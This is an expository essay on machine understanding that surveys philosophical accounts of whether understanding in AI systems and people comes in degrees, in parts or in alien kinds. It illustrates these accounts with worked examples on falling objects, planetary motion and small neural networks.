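# Graded, partial and alien understanding in AI systems

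## What is being asked when people ask whether an AI system understands?

Machine understanding is the grasp, if any, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has of a subject such as a language, a game or the way objects fall. Philosophers were debating it long before any AI system was a plausible candidate for it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made the question practical, because people now take medical and legal advice from them, and how far to trust that advice depends partly on what, if anything, the models understand. Most people ask whether an AI system understands as though the answer must be yes or no, and some researchers agree that it must. Others hold that understanding comes in degrees, that a system can understand part of a subject and not the rest, or that what these systems have differs in kind from human understanding.

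Whether an AI system understands is hard to answer with a plain yes or no, given what these systems do. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes two opposing reactions. One is to ask how a system could succeed at a task without understanding it, and the other is to ask how it could fail at a different task if it understood anything. Both are fair, sometimes about the same system. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and colleagues trained a network on street directions in Manhattan and then asked it for routes. As Vafa explains in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, 99% of its directions were accurate. But when the team reconstructed the map those directions implied, they found invented roads, a jump across Central Park and diagonals through a grid of right angles. The network seems to know Manhattan well if judged by its directions, but to have no conception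 of the place if judged by the map.

### How the systems learn

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights start out random. To build a network that finds tumours in scans, engineers feed it hundreds of scans with tumours and hundreds without. They measure how wrong its answers are, which they call the loss, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds the network answers well, though nobody wrote down what a tumour looks like.

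The network is a function f_θ from inputs x to outputs y, where θ stands for all the weights. Training adjusts θ to bring f_θ(x) close to the right y across the training data, but a network might do this by simply storing the training answers. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave networks examples with random labels, so that there was no rule to find, and the networks still fitted every label. With real labels, the same kind of network also did well on new cases. A perfect score on the training data therefore shows very little about whether a network has learned a rule. Researchers hold back some cases, the test data, to check for generalisation, which is success on cases that were not in the training data.

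A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It computes P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}), the probability of each possible token given all the earlier ones. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers first train it to predict tokens in a body of text that often contains trillions of words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. In posttraining, they turn it into a chatbot by adjusting its weights further, using sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

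The task a language model was trained on can't settle by itself whether the model understands words, because it doesn't fully describe what the trained model does. Posttraining also optimises for things other than prediction. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model only predicts words and so cannot understand any. Rejecting that inference leaves open whether language models understand, and answering the question requires examining the trained network.

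Researchers use a few terms for what they find inside a network. For example, a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are", not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A network that gets this right may have a pattern of internal activity that stands for a plural subject. Such a pattern is called a feature, and it is often a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the activity levels of the network's units. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property like this from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and observe the effect on the network's output. Lasri and colleagues, whose work Millière and Buckner cite, erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activity and found that its subject–verb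 agreement got worse. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation, such as matching the verb to its subject.

### Which system, and which target?

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose putting all such questions in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. "Does AI understand language?" specifies neither S nor T precisely. T might be the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

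S is just as ambiguous, and the paper distinguishes four levels. A base system is a technique or architecture, such as language models as a class. A trained system is a particular model with its weights frozen, such as GPT-4. An embedded system is a trained model together with resources it uses while running, such as a web search or a person's hints. A distributed system is the whole ensemble of models, tools and people, and its understanding need not be located in any single part. The levels have human counterparts: the species, the graduates of a certain school, those graduates with pencil and paper, and the scientific community. A claim can be true at one level and false at another. GPT-4 with a person coaching it through a logic problem may succeed where GPT-4 alone does not, which leaves open whether to credit the model or the pair. Many commercial products also pass queries among several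 models under a single name, so an outsider may not know which system is answering.

Accounts also differ over what it means to "understand". On a model-based account, understanding consists in having certain internal representations or algorithms, perhaps a world model, which is an internal structure that mirrors how things in the world relate. On an ability-based account, it consists in being able to do certain things, such as make predictions, solve problems or say what would have happened if things had been different. Both camps run tests and may look inside the system, but they disagree about whether what they find is the understanding itself or only evidence for it.

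### A table and a formula

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a stored list of distances for different times, with no rule connecting them. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION can score lower because it ignores air friction, which affected the observations stored in the table.

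Two imaginary scientists accept all of this but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark thinks scoring well on tests is at least part of what understanding is, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the scores as indirect evidence and picks EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which LOOK-UP's table leaves implicit at best.

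For a time that is not in the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. This seems to support Dr Decode's verdict that EQUATION understands more, but an ability-based account can reach the same verdict. If the ability that matters is success on new cases, only EQUATION has it. On this view, Dr Benchmark's mistake was to count one test score as the whole ability. The two accounts can still disagree about why EQUATION understands more. The ability-based account treats answering at 2.5 seconds as part of what understanding falling objects is, while Dr Decode's account treats it as a sign of the formula inside.

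Both accounts have problems. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person keeps misapplying it, and few would say that this person understands gravitation. Having the right contents is therefore not enough unless the person can also use them correctly. The ability theorist has to say how far success on a finite set of tests generalises. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? Test scores also lose their value as evidence once developers optimise for the test.

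A harder case for the ability theorist comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that converses intelligently by finding the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. Block meant it as an objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. A new time value exposes LOOK-UP because its table has gaps, but no conversation can expose Blockhead, because its table covers every exchange. Anyone who still denies that Blockhead understands must appeal to something other than its replies, such as how it produces them. John Searle's Chinese Room makes a related point with a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions.

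Real language models are not Blockheads. A table with a reply for every string of twenty tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about 10^94 rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner point out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also produce text found nowhere in their training data. The better sceptical position is that they interpolate, or fill in between familiar examples. If LOOK-UP held frictionless values and joined neighbouring entries with straight lines, it would give 31.9 metres at 2.5 seconds, close to the formula's 30.6. But extending the line between its entries for two and three seconds out to ten would give 216 metres, where the formula gives 490. A sceptic who holds this position expects language models to do well near their training data and badly far from it, and can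 cite cases in which a superficial rewording of a task makes performance collapse.

Some people would also deny that EQUATION understands, because it has never had any connection with a falling object. Chen and colleagues treat such a connection as an optional requirement about a system's history, which one can add to either account. When an image classifier outputs "class 949", the output is about strawberries because the photographs behind the label were of strawberries. Some philosophers argue that language models can refer to strawberries in a similar way, through people who had encountered strawberries and wrote the training text. Critics reply that a proper connection requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

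Another possible requirement for understanding is experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she can use the word correctly. Perhaps a system that feels nothing can't understand love or grief either. On one view, it is more plausible that experience is sometimes a necessary cause of understanding than that it is the understanding itself. Feeling love may be the only way to build a model of love, but the understanding consists in having the model. The requirement is less compelling for understanding how objects fall.

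### Three ways to refuse a yes or no

Even after people agree on S, T and the verb, yes or no may be the wrong sort of answer, because understanding may be a matter of degree. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers about intelligence, and some objected to the questions because they saw intelligence as a matter of degree. One wrote that language models have broader knowledge and better language comprehension than any earlier system, but that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent. Theories that treat understanding as a matter of degree disagree about what varies.

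A system may also understand only part of a subject. Vafa's network could give directions between points in Manhattan but had no coherent map of the streets. Calling this 50% understanding of Manhattan would be silly. It is better to divide the subject into smaller parts, such as routes and street layout, and ask whether the system understands each one.

The understanding may instead be of a different kind. Højer and colleagues avoided a scale of intelligence partly because some researchers, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, think there are different sorts of cognition with no ranking among them. A bat, for example, isn't partway to being a person. A separate argument is needed to establish what would make a machine's understanding alien in this sense rather than merely incomplete.

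Graded, partial and alien understanding are easy to confuse because the same failure can fit all three. A chatbot that misses a question most children get right may have a shallow grasp of the subject, a gap at that point, or a way of handling the subject that the question wasn't designed to detect. We can't tell which from one wrong answer. A sceptic who denies that the system is capable of understanding at all will reject all three descriptions, since they assume that it is.

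### What researchers think

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the dispute at a time when opinion was sharply divided. One camp held that the models truly understood language, though not yet as well as people, and pointed to their scores on tests of language understanding. The other held that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, as when a model uses the word "tickle" without ever having felt one.

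The test scores were weaker evidence of understanding than they looked. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a task that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the correct answer. When they altered the data to remove such cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether statistical correlation on a vast scale might still amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding, rather than concluding that machines understand nothing. They also asked whether relying on such correlations should then be called a "shortcut".

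Mitchell and Krakauer also cited a poll that became the standard evidence of the split. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle language, in May and June 2022. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 51% agreed while 49% did not. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, but the reported percentages cover only the 327 who had recently published in the field. The survey team deliberately left "understand" undefined, so the even split may partly reflect different uses of the word. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had access to images and other data. For text-only models, it was 61% in the United States and 31%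 in Europe.

In a survey that Højer and colleagues ran between November 2024 and January 2025, only 36% of respondents listed understanding among the things that language models lacked. They read this as a change since 2022. It may be one, but the earlier poll asked what some model could do in principle, while theirs asked what current models lacked. Leaving an item unmarked is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks models have it, since 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking even though chatbots have no bodies. Only about 29% agreed that the systems were intelligent. All of these answers predate today's leading models.

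Experts in 2026 still disagree, and several reject likeness to people as the measure. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell now describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that she thinks science lacks adequate methods for measuring it. In September the magazine Undark interviewed five specialists about machine intelligence. Antipov (2026), in *А ИИ вообще разумен?*, reports that the linguist Emily Bender sees no convincing sign of thought in the models and holds that readers supply the meaning. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar counts learning from data and adapting to circumstances as intelligence, even when it is unlike a person's. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that there is any single ability called intelligence. Downes (2026), in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*,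 a commentary on the same interviews, complains that most of the five treat human and machine intelligence as fundamentally different without explaining why. Downes suspects that they don't know, because nobody can yet say how people attach meaning to words.

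## Does understanding come in degrees, and degrees of what?

Understanding seems to come in degrees, while knowledge of a fact is usually all or nothing. Many people would say that one person understands the French Revolution better than another, but few would say that one person knows the capital of France better than another. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives this difference as a prominent reason for thinking that understanding and knowledge are distinct.

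Philosophers distinguish several kinds of understanding, and the two that matter most here both come in degrees. Understanding-why is understanding why something is the case, not just knowing that it is. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa imagines Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and her first-year student Bill. Both understand why the sky is blue, but Bill grasps only a tiny fraction of what Susan does about the causes, the theory behind them and the experiments. Objectual understanding is understanding a whole subject, such as chess or planetary motion. It can vary more, since a person can understand one part of a subject well and another badly.

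Khalifa thinks that an account of understanding-why already covers everything important about objectual understanding. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither kind of understanding reduces to the other. They disagree about eighteenth-century biologists who classified animals by their anatomy and could predict features that they couldn't explain. Some philosophers say that these biologists understood the animal kingdom to some extent. Khalifa replies that an explanation would always have given them more understanding. That may be true, but they could still have had some understanding without one. Once understanding comes in degrees, the dispute over whether it requires explanation often becomes one over how much of it does.

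An account of degrees of understanding has to specify what the scale measures. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, sorts existing accounts by their starting point. Some define minimal understanding and describe how to improve on it, some define maximal understanding and measure how far people fall short of it, and some directly describe what it is to understand a thing to a given degree.

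### Distance from an ideal

In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) argues that how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how close they come to maximal understanding of it. Someone would have maximal understanding if they knew every true statement that describes the phenomenon and its place among other phenomena, and if that knowledge were fully connected.

Kelp uses a case about litmus paper to show why the knowledge must be connected. Suppose someone learns four facts: a sample turned blue litmus paper red, acids and only acids do this, the sample is an acid, and the paper turned red because the sample is an acid. If they heard each fact from a different source in a different language and have not yet put them together, they understand much less than someone who knows the same facts and has. Teaching them further facts about how the four are related may not help, because they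 could hold those separately too. In Kelp's sense, knowledge is connected when a person's reasons for believing things follow the relations between the things themselves, as when they believe the sample is an acid because it turned the paper red.

Kelp remarks that completeness might measure breadth and connectedness might measure depth, but doesn't develop the idea. Kelp also doesn't say how many missing facts count as much as one missing connection.

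Khalifa had earlier proposed a different ideal in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, which holds that we should judge other routes to understanding by how well they replicate what a good and correct explanation provides. Kelp objects with the example of a student who learns the right explanation of why objects of different masses fall with the same acceleration, then hears a rival explanation that sounds just as good, and finally learns an argument that rules out the rival. The student understands better at the end than at the start, although their explanation hasn't changed.

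Khalifa's 2017 book, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, starts with minimal understanding and comparisons between people's understanding, and derives the ideal from them. A person ideally understands why something is so if it is logically impossible for anyone to understand it better. Other things being equal, one person understands better than another if they grasp more of what Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus, the set of all correct explanations and the relations between them. For the blue sky, the nexus includes the short wavelength of blue light, the way air molecules scatter it, the mix of colours in sunlight, the absorption of violet light high in the atmosphere and the workings of the eye. Knowing each of these and knowing how they fit together both count. The book also allows for Kelp's student. According to New Books Network's interview about the book, people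 improve their understanding partly by comparing rival explanations and rejecting some of them.

### Several dimensions at once

Baumberger doubts that there is one kind of maximum for every subject, and describes degrees directly. On this account, an agent A understands a subject S by means of a theory T only if A is sufficiently committed to T. How well A understands S then depends on three things:

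1. how well A grasps T, meaning how well A can use it;
2. how well T answers to the facts;
3. how well justified A's commitment to T is.

"Theory" here includes models, diagrams and works of history. Baumberger draws mainly on climate science and illustrates each dimension with a pair of cases that differ only in that dimension. If two scientists can both run the same climate model and interpret its results, but only one can predict roughly what would happen if part of the model were different, that scientist grasps it better. A model that represents the carbon cycle fits the facts better than one that takes greenhouse gas levels as given, and can improve understanding even if its forecasts are no more accurate. A scientist who can judge the model's reliability firsthand has a better justified commitment to it than one who relies on colleagues' word.

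Commitment to a theory, by contrast, is required for understanding, but being more committed doesn't make a person understand the subject better. Baumberger discusses Daniel Wilkenfeld's case of a scientist who builds a correct model of the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, then falls victim to a cover-up, comes to doubt the model and stops using it. Baumberger says that the explosion can be understood by means of the model, but that the scientist no longer understands it. A person can be committed to a theory without believing it, as long as they accept it, which means being prepared to use it for certain purposes.

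Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes understanding almost entirely in terms of what a person can do with an explanation. Suppose q is the reason why p. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of why p, give one in their own words, infer p from q, and offer q as the explanation when told p. They can also do the last two things for a similar case, inferring p′ from q′ and explaining p′ by q′. A student who has memorised "the sky is blue because air scatters short wavelengths most" can manage some of this, but will struggle when asked about a planet whose air scatters long wavelengths most. People can have more or fewer of these abilities, and each to a greater or lesser extent, so the list also works as a rough scale of understanding.

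Catherine Elgin questions the second of Baumberger's dimensions, fit with the facts. *Understanding and the Facts* (2007) considers a child who thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and today's apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, yet the child understands evolution better than someone who thinks that humans never evolved. Scientists also use statements that they know to be false. Physicists would say that EQUATION's formula, ½gt², helps them understand falling objects partly because it leaves out air. Philosophers who insist on truth reply, as Chen and colleagues report, that the false part of a helpful idealisation isn't what helps. On their view, the formula gives understanding because it is right about gravity. Baumberger's account can accommodate both sides up to a point, because it requires only that a theory resemble its subject in the respects that matter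 for the purpose.

An earlier account of Wilkenfeld's gives understanding two dimensions, the accuracy of a person's representation and the good inferences they can draw from it. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld proposes that a person understands something better the more useful information they can generate about it from a short, accurate representation. A long table like LOOK-UP's takes far more space than ½gt² and yields fewer distances. Chen and colleagues class the compression account as a hybrid, because it requires both something inside the system and the ability to use it. Researchers can measure compression in a neural network using description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule together with whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Shortness alone can't be the standard because, as Wei points out, a compressed representation must keep enough information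 to support an explanation.

### What "deeper" means

Chen and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "deep" understanding. On a model-based account, understanding is deeper when the system's internal model is more basic. Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, because one can derive Kepler's from Newton's. On an ability-based account, understanding is deeper when the system succeeds more often or over a wider range, including on unfamiliar cases and on questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, an essay on scientific explanation, offers a rough measure of this second kind of depth, based on the number and variety of such what-if questions a person can answer.

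Model-based and ability-based accounts can disagree about which of two programs understands more. EQUATION treats g as fixed, but a second program might calculate it from the planet's mass and radius. On a model-based account, the second program already understands falling objects more deeply, because it contains the more basic law. On an ability-based account, the two programs are equal so long as every question is about a fall near the Earth's surface. If someone asks how far an object falls on the Moon in 2.5 seconds, the second program can use the Moon's mass and radius and answer about 5 metres, while EQUATION still answers 30.6. Ability theorists can reply, much as they did about LOOK-UP, that the second program had the wider ability before anyone asked about the Moon.

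If understanding also requires a history or an experience, it can come in degrees in two more ways. A system that has received images of strawberries has a more direct connection with them than one that has received only text, and a person who has tasted strawberries has a richer experience of them than one who has only read about them. Test scores may not show either difference.

### Where "understands" begins

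People usually say that someone understands or doesn't, without stating a degree, and several of these philosophers think that the context decides how much understanding is enough. Khalifa's understanding of why a car moves is good enough for driving, which takes little more than knowing about the gas pedal, but it falls short of a repair shop's standards. In an example from Wilkenfeld, which Kelp retells, primary school teachers discussing exam results may truly say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, but a committee hiring a professor of geography could not truly say so of the same pupil.

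Kelp suggests that the threshold for understanding depends on a task. "She understands P" is true in a conversation if she knows enough about P that she would probably succeed at the task relevant to the conversation, supposing she also had any other skills the task requires. So on Kelp's account, a student who fails a written chemistry exam because of dyslexia still understands chemistry if they know enough of it to pass.

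The threshold for understanding has also moved over the centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that *episteme*, the Greek word closest to "understanding", meant an exceptionally high achievement in Plato and Aristotle, whereas people today readily credit each other with low-grade understanding. So two people can disagree about whether a student or a chatbot understands chemistry, even if they agree about everything it can do, because they have different tasks in mind.

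### A logic of better understanding

Wei builds this shifting standard into a formal logic and illustrates it with the question of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit may count as understanding in a classroom. The same answer would not be enough in an undergraduate astrophysics seminar, and an undergraduate's answer might not be enough for a panel of experts, even though neither person's understanding has changed.

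The logic gives each level of understanding its own operator. K_i φ means agent i knows that φ, and U_i^n φ means i reaches level n in understanding why φ. This requires that i know that φ and that the same explanation, of grade n or higher, be available to i in every situation i can't rule out. Anyone who reaches a level also reaches all the lower ones. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, and a typical scientist is at some higher level. Ideal understanding, U_i^ω φ, requires every finite level. The degree deg_i(φ) is the highest level i reaches, or 0 if i reaches none.

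Wei then adds a connective for "understands better than":

(i ≻ j)φ is true exactly when K_j φ and deg_i(φ) > deg_j(φ).

Suppose that the child is at level 1, the undergraduate at level 2 and the expert at level 5. Then the undergraduate understands why the Earth orbits the Sun better than the child does, and the expert better than either. A bystander who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun but has no idea why is at level 0, so even the child understands better. Someone who doesn't know that the Earth orbits the Sun fails the first condition, so they can't be compared with the others. If there is a top level, "i understands why φ better than j" is only an abbreviation for "j knows that φ, and i meets some standard that j doesn't". Wei proves that if the levels go on without end, no formula without the "better" connective can replace it in every case.

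The logic takes the grades of explanations as given. A higher standard might require explanations that are more specific, better integrated, or hold up better when someone asks what would have happened otherwise, and Wei leaves that choice to whoever applies the logic. The levels also form a single line, so any two agents who know that φ are either equal or one is ahead. The logic cannot express that two agents are hard to compare, so whoever assigns the grades must have already resolved or ignored that problem.

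### When nobody comes out ahead

A simple numerical example illustrates the problem. Suppose an examiner tests three students on planetary motion and gives each a percentage score for breadth, depth and robustness. Breadth is the share of topics a student can handle, depth is the share of questions they can answer from basic principles, and robustness is the share of their correct answers that stay correct when the question is reworded.

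| | Breadth | Depth | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Cal | 40 | 30 | 40 |

Ana and Ben both understand planetary motion better than Cal, since each scores higher than Cal on all three dimensions. Whether Ana or Ben understands it better depends on how the dimensions are weighted. If breadth counts for 60% of the total and the others for 20% each, Ana leads 72 to 58. If depth counts for 60% instead, Ben leads 70 to 52. In general, with weights w_b, w_d and w_r for breadth, depth and robustness, Ana is ahead only if w_b is greater than w_d + ¼w_r.

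Equal weights are a choice too. They put Ben ahead by 63 to 60, but that result depends on how the examiner reports depth. Suppose the examiner uses a scale that stretches the lower end, so that 40 becomes 63 and 80 becomes 89. The students are in the same order on depth as before, yet equal weights now put Ana ahead by 68 to 66. Adding the scores makes sense only if ten points of depth are worth a fixed amount of breadth, and an exam doesn't establish that.

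A pass mark raises the same difficulty. Baumberger allows either a separate threshold for each dimension or one combined threshold that lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. If the examiner requires at least 50 on each dimension, Ben passes and Ana fails, but both pass if the requirement is an average of 60 on the original scale.

Khalifa accepts that there may be no clear fact about who understands better when one person has a weak grasp of the evidence for a very accurate explanation and another has a firm grasp of the evidence for a less accurate one. Sometimes the answer depends on what the understanding is for. According to Baumberger, a scientist who needs reliable projections of a region's climate should prefer a model that is closer to the facts even if it is harder to grasp, while a teacher will often prefer one that is easier to grasp even if it is less accurate.

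A reviewer objected that Baumberger's account, without weights, leaves open many cases that people do have judgments about. Baumberger answered that people's judgments about cases can supply the weights for a given context. To avoid circularity, one can use some of those judgments to set the weights and the rest to test the account, much as climate scientists calibrate a model on only part of their data. This works where people largely agree, but where they don't, it seems more honest to report the separate scores, and the same goes for AI systems.

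### Are these only degrees of knowledge?

One person can know more about Paris than another, even though nobody knows that Paris is the capital of France to a greater extent than anyone else. Perhaps degrees of understanding are just degrees of knowledge about a subject. Kelp roughly agrees, holding that how well a person understands something depends on how much they know about it and how well connected that knowledge is. The litmus case shows that degrees of understanding can't depend only on the number of facts a person knows, but the connections may themselves be a feature of the person's knowledge.

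Abilities are harder for the knowledge view to account for. Of Baumberger's two climate scientists, the one who can anticipate the model's behaviour understands the climate better. A defender of the knowledge view can say that this scientist knows more about the model. Kelp goes further and thinks that a being that knew everything, including what follows from what, would still understand everything even if it couldn't draw a single inference. Ability theorists will disagree, and anyone's intuitions about such a being are hard to trust.

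Idealisations are the more serious difficulty, because nobody can know something false. Kelp says that the account would work nearly as well with justified belief in place of knowledge, but physicists don't believe that air is absent when they use ½gt². They accept the formula for a purpose. Anyone who treats understanding as a kind of knowledge has to hold that the false part contributes nothing to it. That is at least arguable for falling objects, but less plausible for large climate models, in which scientists deliberately distort many processes so that a computer can run the model.

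Philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief. If understanding were only a kind of knowledge, a system without beliefs would understand nothing, however well it scored on tests. Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs, and suggest extending accounts based on belief to cover other internal representations with similar content.

### Is there a minimum?

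A different worry is that degrees of understanding apply only to those who already understand a little. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) describe a threshold of minimal understanding above which we can keep improving. Khalifa also requires some minimal understanding before one person can understand better than another.

Baumberger thinks that accounts which start from a minimum standard for understanding face a dilemma. Stephen Grimm, for instance, credits young children and higher animals with a basic understanding that consists in reliably grasping what depends on what. Adults can also put these dependencies into words. If that skill isn't part of the minimum, it is unclear why adding it produces better understanding rather than understanding plus something else. If it is part of the minimum, the children and animals no longer meet the standard. Kelp thinks that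 starting from a minimum is a basic mistake and explains why so many accounts demand too much.

A scale of understanding can sometimes exclude cases that seem to call for a minimum requirement. Kelp describes a biologist who makes up a detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived on the floor of the Indian Ocean. The biologist can use it to answer all sorts of questions, and we may even suppose that, by luck, the story is true. Kelp says that inventing it has done nothing for the biologist's understanding. This verdict needs no minimum requirement, because a lucky invention adds no knowledge and brings the biologist no closer to the ideal.

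Baumberger's account gives a different result if the biologist comes to accept the story. The story fits the facts and the biologist can use it well, so two of the three dimensions are high and only justification is missing. The biologist would then have some understanding, perhaps a good deal. People who find this absurd have a reason to make justification a requirement for understanding rather than just a dimension of it, while others will probably want as few requirements as possible.

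Baumberger keeps only commitment, and defines it as a policy of using a theory, which requires no particular feeling. The definition is meant to let a research group, or a scientist together with a computer, count as the one who understands. A sceptic about machine understanding can accept every degree on the scale and still object that only a being with beliefs or experiences can be committed to anything.

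## How much can a neural network understand by these measures?

Freeborn proposes an account of understanding that requires neither beliefs nor commitment, so we can apply it to a neural network without first settling whether networks have either. This "systematic understanding" is the ability to predict something about a target from an internal model of it, rather than by luck or rote. A child who can tell unfamiliar dogs from unfamiliar cats has some systematic understanding of them, even if the child can't say how they differ.

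A system has systematic understanding of a property of a target if it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of the target, where "adequate" means good enough for the purpose at hand.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Bridge principles connect the model to the target. These are fixed conventions that turn facts about the target into inputs, and outputs into claims about the target.
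4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

EQUATION, the falling-object program, meets all four conditions. Its model is its formula, and it derives distances by doing the calculation. Its bridge principles are that t stands for seconds since the object's release and the result stands for metres fallen. Without them, the formula would not be about falling objects. LOOK-UP has the same bridge principles but fails the second condition because it is only a table.

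Freeborn counts bridge principles as part of the system only if the designers fix them in advance and the system applies them automatically. Otherwise, a clever interpreter could find almost any content in almost any network. The fourth condition has a similar purpose. If a researcher trains a probe and uses it to read the answer from a network's activity, the network contains the information, but the researcher has derived the answer.

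### Two measures of degree

Freeborn treats memorisation as one end of a scale and offers two ways to measure how far a system is from it. One is description length. Let D be some data and H a hypothesis about them. L(D) is the number of bits it takes to list the data outright, L(H) is the number it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number it takes to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data if

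L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D).

In other words, stating the rule and then correcting its mistakes takes less space than listing everything.

There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and each pair's sum is one of 199 values, which takes about 7.6 bits to specify. A full table of the sums therefore takes about 76,000 bits. A program that adds the two numbers might take 200 bits, and it accounts for every sum. A third system might have an equally short but flawed rule that gets 500 of the pairs wrong, and store the right answers for those. Each stored answer takes about 13.3 bits to identify the pair and 7.6 bits to give the sum, so the exceptions add about 10,500 bits.

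| Bits needed | Numbers from 0 to 99 | Numbers from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 76,000 | 11 million |
| Correct rule | 200 | 200 |
| Flawed rule, with 5% of answers stored | 10,700 | 1.5 million |

All three systems answer every question correctly, so we can't tell them apart by test score. The flawed rule is far better than the table, but 98% of its description deals with 5% of the cases. The correct rule stays the same length as the range of numbers grows, while the table and the list of exceptions get longer, which Freeborn regards as the mark of memorisation. Some small networks move from something like the table to something like the correct rule as they train on sums.

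The other measure is robustness. Let ω be a situation, π(ω) the same situation after a change that should make no difference to the answer, and p̂ the system's prediction. A system that isn't memorising should give p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω)). For example, if the task is to name the animal in a photograph, π might replace the background. The more of these changes a system can withstand, the more it understands.

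Freeborn expects the two measures to agree in most cases, because a compressed model has discarded the incidental details that would make it fragile. But they can disagree. The full table compresses nothing, yet it gives the same answer for 37 + 58 as for 58 + 37 and will pass any such test within its range. A network that recognises boats by the water around them may compress its training photographs well but fail on a boat in a car park. A score on either measure therefore means little unless the system does well on both.

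### From Brahe to Gauss

Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets and could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations, but he did not grasp the pattern behind them. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Gauss could explain why the force weakens with the square. If a field spreads out evenly from a point, the same total amount crosses every sphere centred on it. The area of a sphere grows as r², so the field's strength at any one place falls as 1/r².

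Kepler, Newton and Gauss each seem to have understood planetary motion better than the person before, but the two measures don't fully explain why. Kepler's ellipse compresses Brahe's records a great deal. Newton's law saves little more if the data are only the positions of Mars, but it saves more when we add moons and cannonballs, which it also covers. Gauss's step predicts no new positions.

At the top of the ladder, an accepted regularity follows from something more basic. Freeborn calls this understanding reductive, and calls understanding unifying when a few principles cover many cases. Freeborn's ideal of scientific understanding is reductive, unifying and stated in explicit symbols. Newton came close to this ideal. A person catching a ball is far from it but plainly understands something about how balls move.

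### A doughnut and two models of Mars

Freeborn trained a small network on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The training data were 262,144 points in a cube, each labelled with a number that is negative inside the doughnut, zero on its surface and positive outside. The network learned to predict this number from the point's coordinates. The data had no labels for holes, and no single point carries information about them. When Freeborn extracted the surface where the network's output was zero, it was connected and had exactly one hole, so its genus, the number of holes, was correct.

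Freeborn concludes that the network has some understanding of the torus's topology. This may be right, but the hole alone doesn't establish it. The points lie on a fine grid, so running the same extraction program on the stored training data would also produce a surface with one hole. Compression is better evidence, because the network has 4,481 adjustable numbers, about one for every 58 training points, although correcting its approximate answers would take some further bits.

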